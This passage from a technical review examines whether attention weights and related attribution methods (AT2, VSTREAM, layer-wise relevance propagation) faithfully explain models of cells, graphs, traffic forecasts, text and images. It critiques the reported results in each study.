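The published version adds a similar experiment on scGPT, in which Kendiukhov disabled 20 of the 96 heads and measured the recovery of TRRUST links. This time the scores fell noticeably, from starting values of about 0.8:

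| Tissue | Top 20 heads by TRRUST | 20 random heads (average and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | −0.039 | −0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | −0.046 | −0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | −0.101 | −0.067 ± 0.045 |

The ranked heads did not differ noticeably from random sets of heads, which is better evidence for Kendiukhov's view than the Geneformer result. But the random sets varied so much that the test could have detected only a very large difference.

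Kendiukhov also used simulated cells with a known regulatory network to check that the regression could detect information about gene pairs if it existed. Adding pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But Kendiukhov had rescaled all the simulated genes to the same variance, so variance could not predict anything. A pairwise signal is much easier to find there than in real cells, where single-gene properties already give an AUROC of 0.895.

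### Relevance scores instead of attention

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoid attention weights because these do not depend on which output is being explained. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from one output and passes its value back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at every layer. Each gene gets a positive score if it supported the output and a negative score if it opposed it.

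They first applied this to models that recognise cell types. Ranking genes by relevance placed known marker genes, which biologists use to identify each type, much higher than ranking them by activity did. For blood cell subtypes, the relevance scores agreed better with the known markers when the model was right than when it was wrong. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible. It is also some evidence that the models used the markers, since markers that a model ignored should not have received high relevance.

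The harder test used a simulated network of 128 genes, in which the researchers knew every regulatory link. They trained a version of scGPT to predict the effect of disturbing each gene, then tested whether the relevance scores identified the genes that the disturbed gene directly regulates. As a control, they rewired the network 999 times while preserving every gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. The relevance scores for the disturbed gene's own activity matched the real network better than they matched at least 998 of the 999 rewired networks (p = 0.001). But the match was modest, and the scores did not show whether a gene raises or lowers the activity of its targets.

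A second score, the relevance of the instruction specifying which gene to disturb, matched the network about as well as the model's predictions did. For most purposes, explaining the model therefore revealed little more about the genes than reading its output. The exception was early in training. After five passes through the data, the relevance score already matched the network better than it did in untrained models, but the predictions did not yet match it better than untrained models' predictions did.

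Nobody knows the whole network in real cells, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test as if an analyst knew only which of the six most strongly changed genes were direct targets. All the scores now clearly beat randomly chosen targets, but none did significantly better than on the rewired networks. High scores marked genes that respond strongly, but did not separate direct targets from the rest. An analyst who compared the scores only with random targets would have wrongly concluded that they identify direct targets.

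According to the researchers' own checks, the relevance scores are faithful to the model. But they match the simulated network much less closely than the actual changes in the simulated cells do, because the model learned the network imperfectly and a faithful explanation reproduces the model's errors. By one measure of error, the model's predictions over all genes were worse than always predicting the average disturbed cell.

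### When the model itself is near chance

In a more extreme case, Ali (2026, *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*) trained a graph attention network to identify people with ADHD from gene activity in their blood. The data covered only 76 people, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ADHD. The graph's nodes were genes, and its edges joined genes whose activity was correlated or whose proteins interact.

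The network's AUROC averaged 0.624 over 20 splits of the data, compared with 0.599 for a graph network without attention. In a separate test, Ali trained the network on shuffled diagnoses. The real diagnoses gave 0.644 and the shuffled ones 0.613 on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.327). The shuffled score is well above 0.5 because Ali used the same people to choose the best stage of each training run and to calculate the final score.

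Ali then ranked 475 genes by the average attention on their edges and by permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling a gene's values among people. The rank correlation was −0.35, and −0.57 among the top 100 genes. The correlation between attention and Shapley-based scores was −0.22. By these measures, the network tended to rely least on the genes with the most attention. Ali concludes that attention should be used only to generate hypotheses, and suspects that it followed technical variation, such as the amount of RNA in each sample.

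The conclusion is sound, but the negative correlation may have a simpler cause. The weights over a gene's neighbours sum to one, so they average 0.025 for a gene with 40 neighbours and 0.25 for a gene with four. Averaging over edges therefore tends to give well-connected genes low scores. But shuffling a well-connected gene disturbs many others, so it may have a large effect. Ranking the genes by their number of neighbours would show how much of the correlation this explains.

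Permutation importance is also an unreliable standard here. It measures how much accuracy drops, and the drop can only be small when a model has almost no real accuracy. Ali found no gene whose activity differed reliably between the groups, even within pairs of twins, so even a perfectly faithful ranking would not have revealed a biological cause of ADHD.

The same difficulty arises with medical images. A deletion test can show which patches the breast MRI classifier of Poolpol and colleagues relied on, but those patches may not show a radiologist where a tumour is, because the classifier is wrong on more than two scans in five.

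### Forecasts with real, random and no graphs

Researchers can test how useful a graph is for forecasting by replacing it with a random one. *How Much Graph Is Too Much?* (Maru, Han and Mamidala, 2026) does this for monthly unemployment in US states, hourly electricity demand in 52 regions, and traffic speed at 207 road sensors in Los Angeles. In the model, a recurrent network processes each place's own history. The model then mixes in information from neighbouring places, and a learned gate controls how much.

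The "known" graph in the table joins states with a common border, nearby road sensors, or regions with connected power grids. One random graph gives each place as many neighbours as in the known graph but picks them at random, and another rewires all the edges. Two more graphs join each place to the five others with the most similar history, one using the raw values and the other using changes over time after subtracting the average change across all places. The figures are total errors as a percentage of the total observed value, averaged over three training runs.

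| Graph | Unemployment | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Known | 1.36 | 7.64 | 5.27 |
| Random neighbours | 1.27 | 7.81 | 5.31 |
| Rewired | 1.26 | 7.56 | 5.36 |
| Correlated values | 1.25 | 7.48 | 5.11 |
| Correlated changes | 1.23 | 6.87 | 5.00 |

For electricity, the known graph lowers the error by 0.91 points compared with no graph, and the rewired graph lowers it by 0.82 points. About 90% of the benefit therefore does not depend on which regions the graph connects, so the known graph's improvement over no graph is not good evidence that demand in one region depends on the regions connected to it. Data from any group of regions may be enough to reveal a movement that all regions share, or the extra layer and gate may make the model more flexible. Testing a graph that connects each region only to itself would help separate these explanations.

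The result for unemployment is starker, with state borders no better than random edges and on average slightly worse. Maru and colleagues write that all the graphs have errors between 1.23 and 1.27%, but their own figures give an error of 1.36% for the known graph, which is based on state borders. A single national trend accounts for 93% of the variation in these data, which leaves little for particular neighbours to add. The model without a graph also varied a good deal between runs (a standard deviation of 0.40), so even the benefit of having a graph is uncertain.

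The choice of edges matters much only for traffic. There, the model using the graph of correlated changes has an error of 6.87%, while the models using known and random graphs all have errors close to that of the model without a graph. This result fits the concern of Wu and colleagues, who used the same road sensors, that a road map misses useful connections. It does not show that congestion travels along the new edges, and Maru and colleagues state that their method does not identify causes.

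How a model uses the graph can matter more than the graph itself. For electricity, forecasts using the same known graph had an error of 5.27% with the gate and 9.21% without it. Testing only the version without the gate would have suggested that grid connections harm forecasts. The study also included AGCRN, which learns its own adjacency matrix and had errors of 2.14% for unemployment, 7.83% for traffic and 6.06% for electricity. It beat the model without any graph only on electricity, and only slightly. If a learned matrix does not improve the forecasts, its large entries are poor evidence of real connections.

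These comparisons involve training a new model for every graph. Like ROAR, they measure what information a graph can contribute, but they don't show which edges a particular trained model relies on.

### Communities in a learned matrix

Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal (2025) go further in interpreting such a matrix in *Beyond Attention*. Their traffic model, InterGAT, replaces graph attention with four learned matrices, one per head, that are the same for every input, as in Graph WaveNet. On data from 156 roads in Shenzhen, the average error of 15-minute forecasts fell from 4.61 with ordinary graph attention to 2.86 with InterGAT.

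They then divided the road map into communities, groups of closely connected roads, and compared the average weight within communities with the average weight between them. Their contrast is

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\mu_{\text{between}}}$$

averaged over divisions into 2 to 32 communities. It was 3.27 for the fourth head, so weights within communities were more than four times as large as weights between them. For the third head it was 0.64. Alisetti and colleagues conclude that the model recovers the structure of the graph without having seen it, and that its heads specialise in local or global patterns.

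A contrast of 3.27 is hard to attribute to chance, but 0.64 might be due to chance. To check, one could shuffle the road names many times, recalculate the contrast each time, and count how often it is at least 0.64. Even a clear result could arise because neighbouring roads share rush hours, not because they influence each other.

The evidence from removal is indirect. Alisetti and colleagues replaced the whole matrix with other kinds and retrained the model. The plain road map gave an error of 4.59, hardly better than ordinary attention. The road map with trainable weights gave 3.06, and covariances between roads with trainable weights gave 3.01. Trainable weights on the road map achieved about 88% of the improvement that the freely learned matrix did. These results show that trainable weights are useful, but not that the forecasts depend on the communities.

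One could test whether the communities matter to the forecasts by setting the largest within-community entries to zero, without retraining the model, and comparing the rise in error with the rise after zeroing equally large entries between communities. Matching the size of the entries is important because large entries probably matter more wherever they are. If both removals raised the error equally, the communities would be a pattern in the matrix with no special role in the forecasts.

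## Fitting attention to measured removal effects

Attention weights can rank the importance of inputs poorly and still contain information about the effects of removing parts of the input. A large language model has hundreds of attention heads. If a few of them track the text that the model uses and the rest do not, averaging over all heads will obscure the useful ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore measure the effects of removal on a sample of texts and use them to learn how much each head's weights should count. They call this method AT2 ("Attribution with Attention").

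In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, had to find the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in a report of an American football match. It answered 21 yards and added that Rackers had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model wrote this second sentence, one attention head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report. Two other heads put high weights on seemingly unrelated passages.

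### One coefficient per head

AT2 explains a generated sentence by giving a score to each "source", which can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage of the input. It learns how to calculate the scores in four steps:

1. The language model responds to 2,000 prompts.
2. For each response, the experimenter removes a random selection of sources, each with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to their tokens. The experimenter then records the probability that the model still gives to the sentence it originally wrote, and repeats this 32 times with different selections.
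3. For every source and every head, AT2 adds up the attention that the sentence's tokens gave to the source in the original run, and averages over the sentence's tokens.
4. An optimiser looks for one coefficient per head such that the weighted attention predicts the recorded probabilities as well as possible.

If $a_{i,\ell h}$ is the attention to source $i$ from head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient, the score of the source is

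$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{i,\ell h}$$

The prediction for any removal is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. Training maximises the correlation between these sums and the log-odds of the recorded probabilities. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the heads. Scoring a new text takes only the third step and the formula, with no further removals.

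Suppose a model has two heads and the input has three sentences, A, B and C. The first head gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 of its attention, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.4 for both A and B and 0.2 for C. If training produces coefficients of 4 for the first head and 1 for the second, the scores are 1.4, 2.9 and 0.7, so B scores well above A. Coefficients can also be negative, so a score, unlike an attention weight, can show that a source counts against the sentence.

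### Two measures

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores and measures the fall in the log-probability of the generated sentence $Y$:

$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

In the example, suppose the sentence has a probability of 0.80 with the full input and 0.10 without B. The top-1 drop is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 8, which is about 2.08. It would be the same if the probability fell from 0.008 to 0.001. Using the ratio matters because a long sentence has a tiny probability even when the model has high confidence in its content, so the plain differences in probability that DeYoung and colleagues used would be close to zero.

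The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores together. The experimenter removes many random sets of sources, ranks the results by the actual probability of the sentence, ranks them again by the sum of the remaining scores, and calculates the rank correlation. Four removals might give these results:

| Remaining sentences | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.3 | 0.60 |
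| B and C | 3.6 | 0.70 |
| A and C | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two rows, which gives an LDS of 0.8.

### Results on text

The main tests used Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of news articles and on three sets of questions about supplied documents. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this model, the sources included sentences or tokens of that reasoning. Each data set contributed 400 test examples.

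AT2 beat both averaged attention and gradients throughout. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 worked well there with the same attention weights, so the averaging caused the poor results. AT2 also performed about as well as a much slower method that, like LIME, removes random sources from each new text and fits a separate linear model to the results. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general collection of instructions as when learned from the task itself, and those learned with single tokens as sources also worked for whole sentences.

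Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the language model, as many as it would take to explain 2,000 responses separately with 32 removals each. After that, scoring a sentence takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the attention weights must be recomputed. Training AT2 is therefore worthwhile for explaining many outputs of one model, but not for explaining only a handful.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 removals per question. The gain shows that the scores are useful, but the evidence of faithfulness comes from the removal measures, because a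 search engine that used no information about the model might also pick out the right passages.

### Image regions

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason at length about a picture. The method, VSTREAM, uses a separate vision model to divide the picture into regions, typically between 16 and 128. It then learns one coefficient per attention head by removing regions at random and measuring the effect. Training takes about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. After training, VSTREAM can show which regions support each step of the reasoning while the model is still writing.

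The test covered four models and five kinds of task: mathematics, science, documents, writing code from a picture, and general questions. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and the other three models gave similar ones:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
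| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A top-5 drop of 1.00 means the probability falls to 37% of its original value, and a drop of 0.29 means it falls to 75%. VSTREAM matches the best of the slow methods and runs about as fast as reading off the attention weights.

The random scores have a surprisingly high LDS, probably because they are all positive. Their sum would then mostly reflect how many regions remain, and the model's words are generally more probable when more of the picture is left. The LDS of 0.40 for averaged attention is therefore only slightly better than that of scores with no information about which regions matter. For the same reason, an LDS reported without a random baseline is hard to interpret.

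The coefficients also appear to transfer less well once the random baseline is subtracted. When Kang and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on documents, the LDS was 0.54, compared with 0.70 after training on documents. They describe most such transfers as keeping 75 to 90% of the performance, but measured from the random score of 0.32 on documents, the mathematics coefficients keep only 58% of the gain. Training on a mixture of all five tasks removed the loss. Coefficients learned from natural images also reached 0.67 on questions about medical scans, higher than any transfer between single tasks, perhaps because the kind of question matters more than the kind of image.

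Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. Their predictions of removal effects stayed about equally accurate throughout reasoning that led to a correct answer, but became less accurate after about the first fifth of reasoning that led to a wrong one. They see this decline as a possible early warning of failure, but detecting it requires real removals, which the method is meant to avoid. The scores are therefore least reliable for finding out why a model went wrong, which is where they would be most useful.

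### What a fitted score inherits

AT2 learns to predict the effect of blocking attention to about half of the input, and both measures used to evaluate it also rely on removal. If the model's response is partly an artefact of how unusual these blocked inputs are, AT2 will learn the artefact and score higher for it. Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting and replacing tokens can produce conflicting results for the same explanation. A fair check of AT2 would therefore fit the coefficients with one kind of removal and test them with another. Blocking attention may also favour a method based on attention, because it changes the same quantity that the method measures.

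A sum of scores cannot represent interactions. Suppose a fact appears in two sentences, and the model's answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them remains and 0.1 if neither does. The best linear fit to random removals gives each sentence a score of 0.4. The fit correctly predicts that removing both sentences lowers the probability by 0.8, but it also predicts a drop of 0.4 from removing only one, which actually has no effect. These scores are still more informative than leave-one-out scores, which would both be zero.

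AT2 may not even match this linear fit, because its scores depend on the attention weights from the complete text. If the model attends to only the first of the two sentences when both are present, the second will get a low score, even though the model would use it if the first were missing. AT2 also uses only the attention from the answer, so it can miss a passage whose content reaches the answer through a token in the question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 ignores interactions between input tokens. They also point out that attention serves the model's whole prediction, not just the word it chose. For example, a model that gives similar probabilities to "cat" and "dog" will attend to evidence for both.

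More flexible formulas do not seem to help much. Kang and colleagues replaced their linear formula with a small neural network that had 256 times as many parameters, but the share of variation explained rose only from 65% to 67%. The missing information may not be in the attention weights they used.

The coefficients are specific to one model, so anyone who switches to another has to repeat the removals and the training. In Phi-3.5-mini, the heads with large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B they are spread more evenly.

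### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used on models of cells, needs no fitting and only one backward pass per explanation. In a purely linear network, it gives exactly the leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines why the two methods differ in Transformers.

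One reason is that attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and AttnLRP, a recent version of the method, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Take the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, that product and $x_3$ get 12 each, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ split the product's 12, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives all three inputs the same score, because setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24.

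You et al. found the same problem in two small attention networks without a softmax, which computed the same function of digit images but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method that doesn't depend on the order of multiplication can still disagree with leave-one-out.

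The other reason is the softmax, which AttnLRP approximates with a straight line. An older version, CP-LRP, avoids the approximation by treating the attention weights as constants and passing relevance only through the values. The table compares the methods on BERT. The removal score is the model's average output when the least relevant tokens are removed first, minus its average output when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better.

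| Ranking | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Removal score, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Ignoring the softmax brings the scores much closer to leave-one-out on the short texts of SST, mainly because of changes in the middle and later layers. This is surprising, since masking a token changes the attention on all the others. Apparently, estimating that change badly moves the scores further from leave-one-out than ignoring it does.

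You and colleagues treat distance from leave-one-out as error, but the removal scores suggest this is wrong for long texts. On IMDB, both kinds of relevance propagation scored at least twice as high as leave-one-out. This is probably because long reviews repeat their verdict, and leave-one-out misses duplicates. A perfect approximation of leave-one-out would have the same weakness. You and colleagues also note that masking tokens may itself cause distribution shift.

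### Training the attention itself

AT2 leaves the language model as it is. Earlier researchers tried to change the model so that its raw weights would make better explanations. Tutek and Šnajder, whose penalty keeps each hidden state of a recurrent network close to its own word, also tried two other changes. One attaches the word's vector to the hidden state, and the other trains the network to guess masked words as well as to classify the text. To see how much the weights then mattered, they replaced them with equal ones. The table shows how many points of F1 this cost:

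| Training | SST | 20 Newsgroups | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Word vector attached | 1.9 | 25.0 | 10.2 |
| Penalty | 7.0 | 39.7 | 56.2 |
| Guessing masked words | 5.9 | 76.3 | 22.8 |

With their normal weights, the altered networks were at most 1.4 points worse than the ordinary one on these data sets. But the effect depends heavily on the architecture. On IMDB, the loss under the penalty shrank from 56.2 points to 7.6 when the network had three recurrent layers instead of one. Tutek and Šnajder warn that their remedy is "by no means" foolproof. They also define faithful weights as weights that concentrate on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

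Chrysostomou and Aletras found that their learned word scores helped most when they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient. The simplest version of the scores cut the average share of words they had to delete to flip a decision from 43% to 16% for one recurrent network and from 52% to 29% for BERT. In hospital records, this meant deleting about 44 words instead of 220. Their explanations also required fewer deletions than leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and a third method in 40 of 50 comparisons.

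However, those comparisons are between explanations of the altered models and explanations of ordinary ones. In most cases, the altered models also needed fewer deletions when the other three methods ranked the words, so part of the improvement probably comes from the altered models' decisions being easier to change. Deleting random words from the inputs to both kinds of model would show how large that part is.

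For graphs, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, start from the observation that adding a few edges or a single node can change both a graph attention network's prediction and the neighbours with the largest weights. They propose a substitute set of weights that meets four conditions:

1. Its top $k$ neighbours are largely the same as those of the original attention.
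2. Its top $k$ neighbours stay largely the same when small amounts of noise are added to the weights.
3. Its predictions stay close to the original ones.
4. Its predictions also change little under such noise.

The third condition is necessary because very different weights can produce the same ranking. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 rank three neighbours in the same order as 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049, but the second set makes the output depend almost entirely on one neighbour. Hu and colleagues find suitable weights by training the network on a combination of four penalties, one per condition. This takes up to one and a half times the usual memory, and they report that it makes the explanations more stable.

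Stability is useful to anyone who has to act on an explanation, but none of the four conditions tests how removing a neighbour changes the prediction. The first condition also ties the new weights to the old ranking. If the original network gives its largest weight to a neighbour that hardly affects the prediction, the substitute can satisfy all four conditions with that neighbour still at the top.
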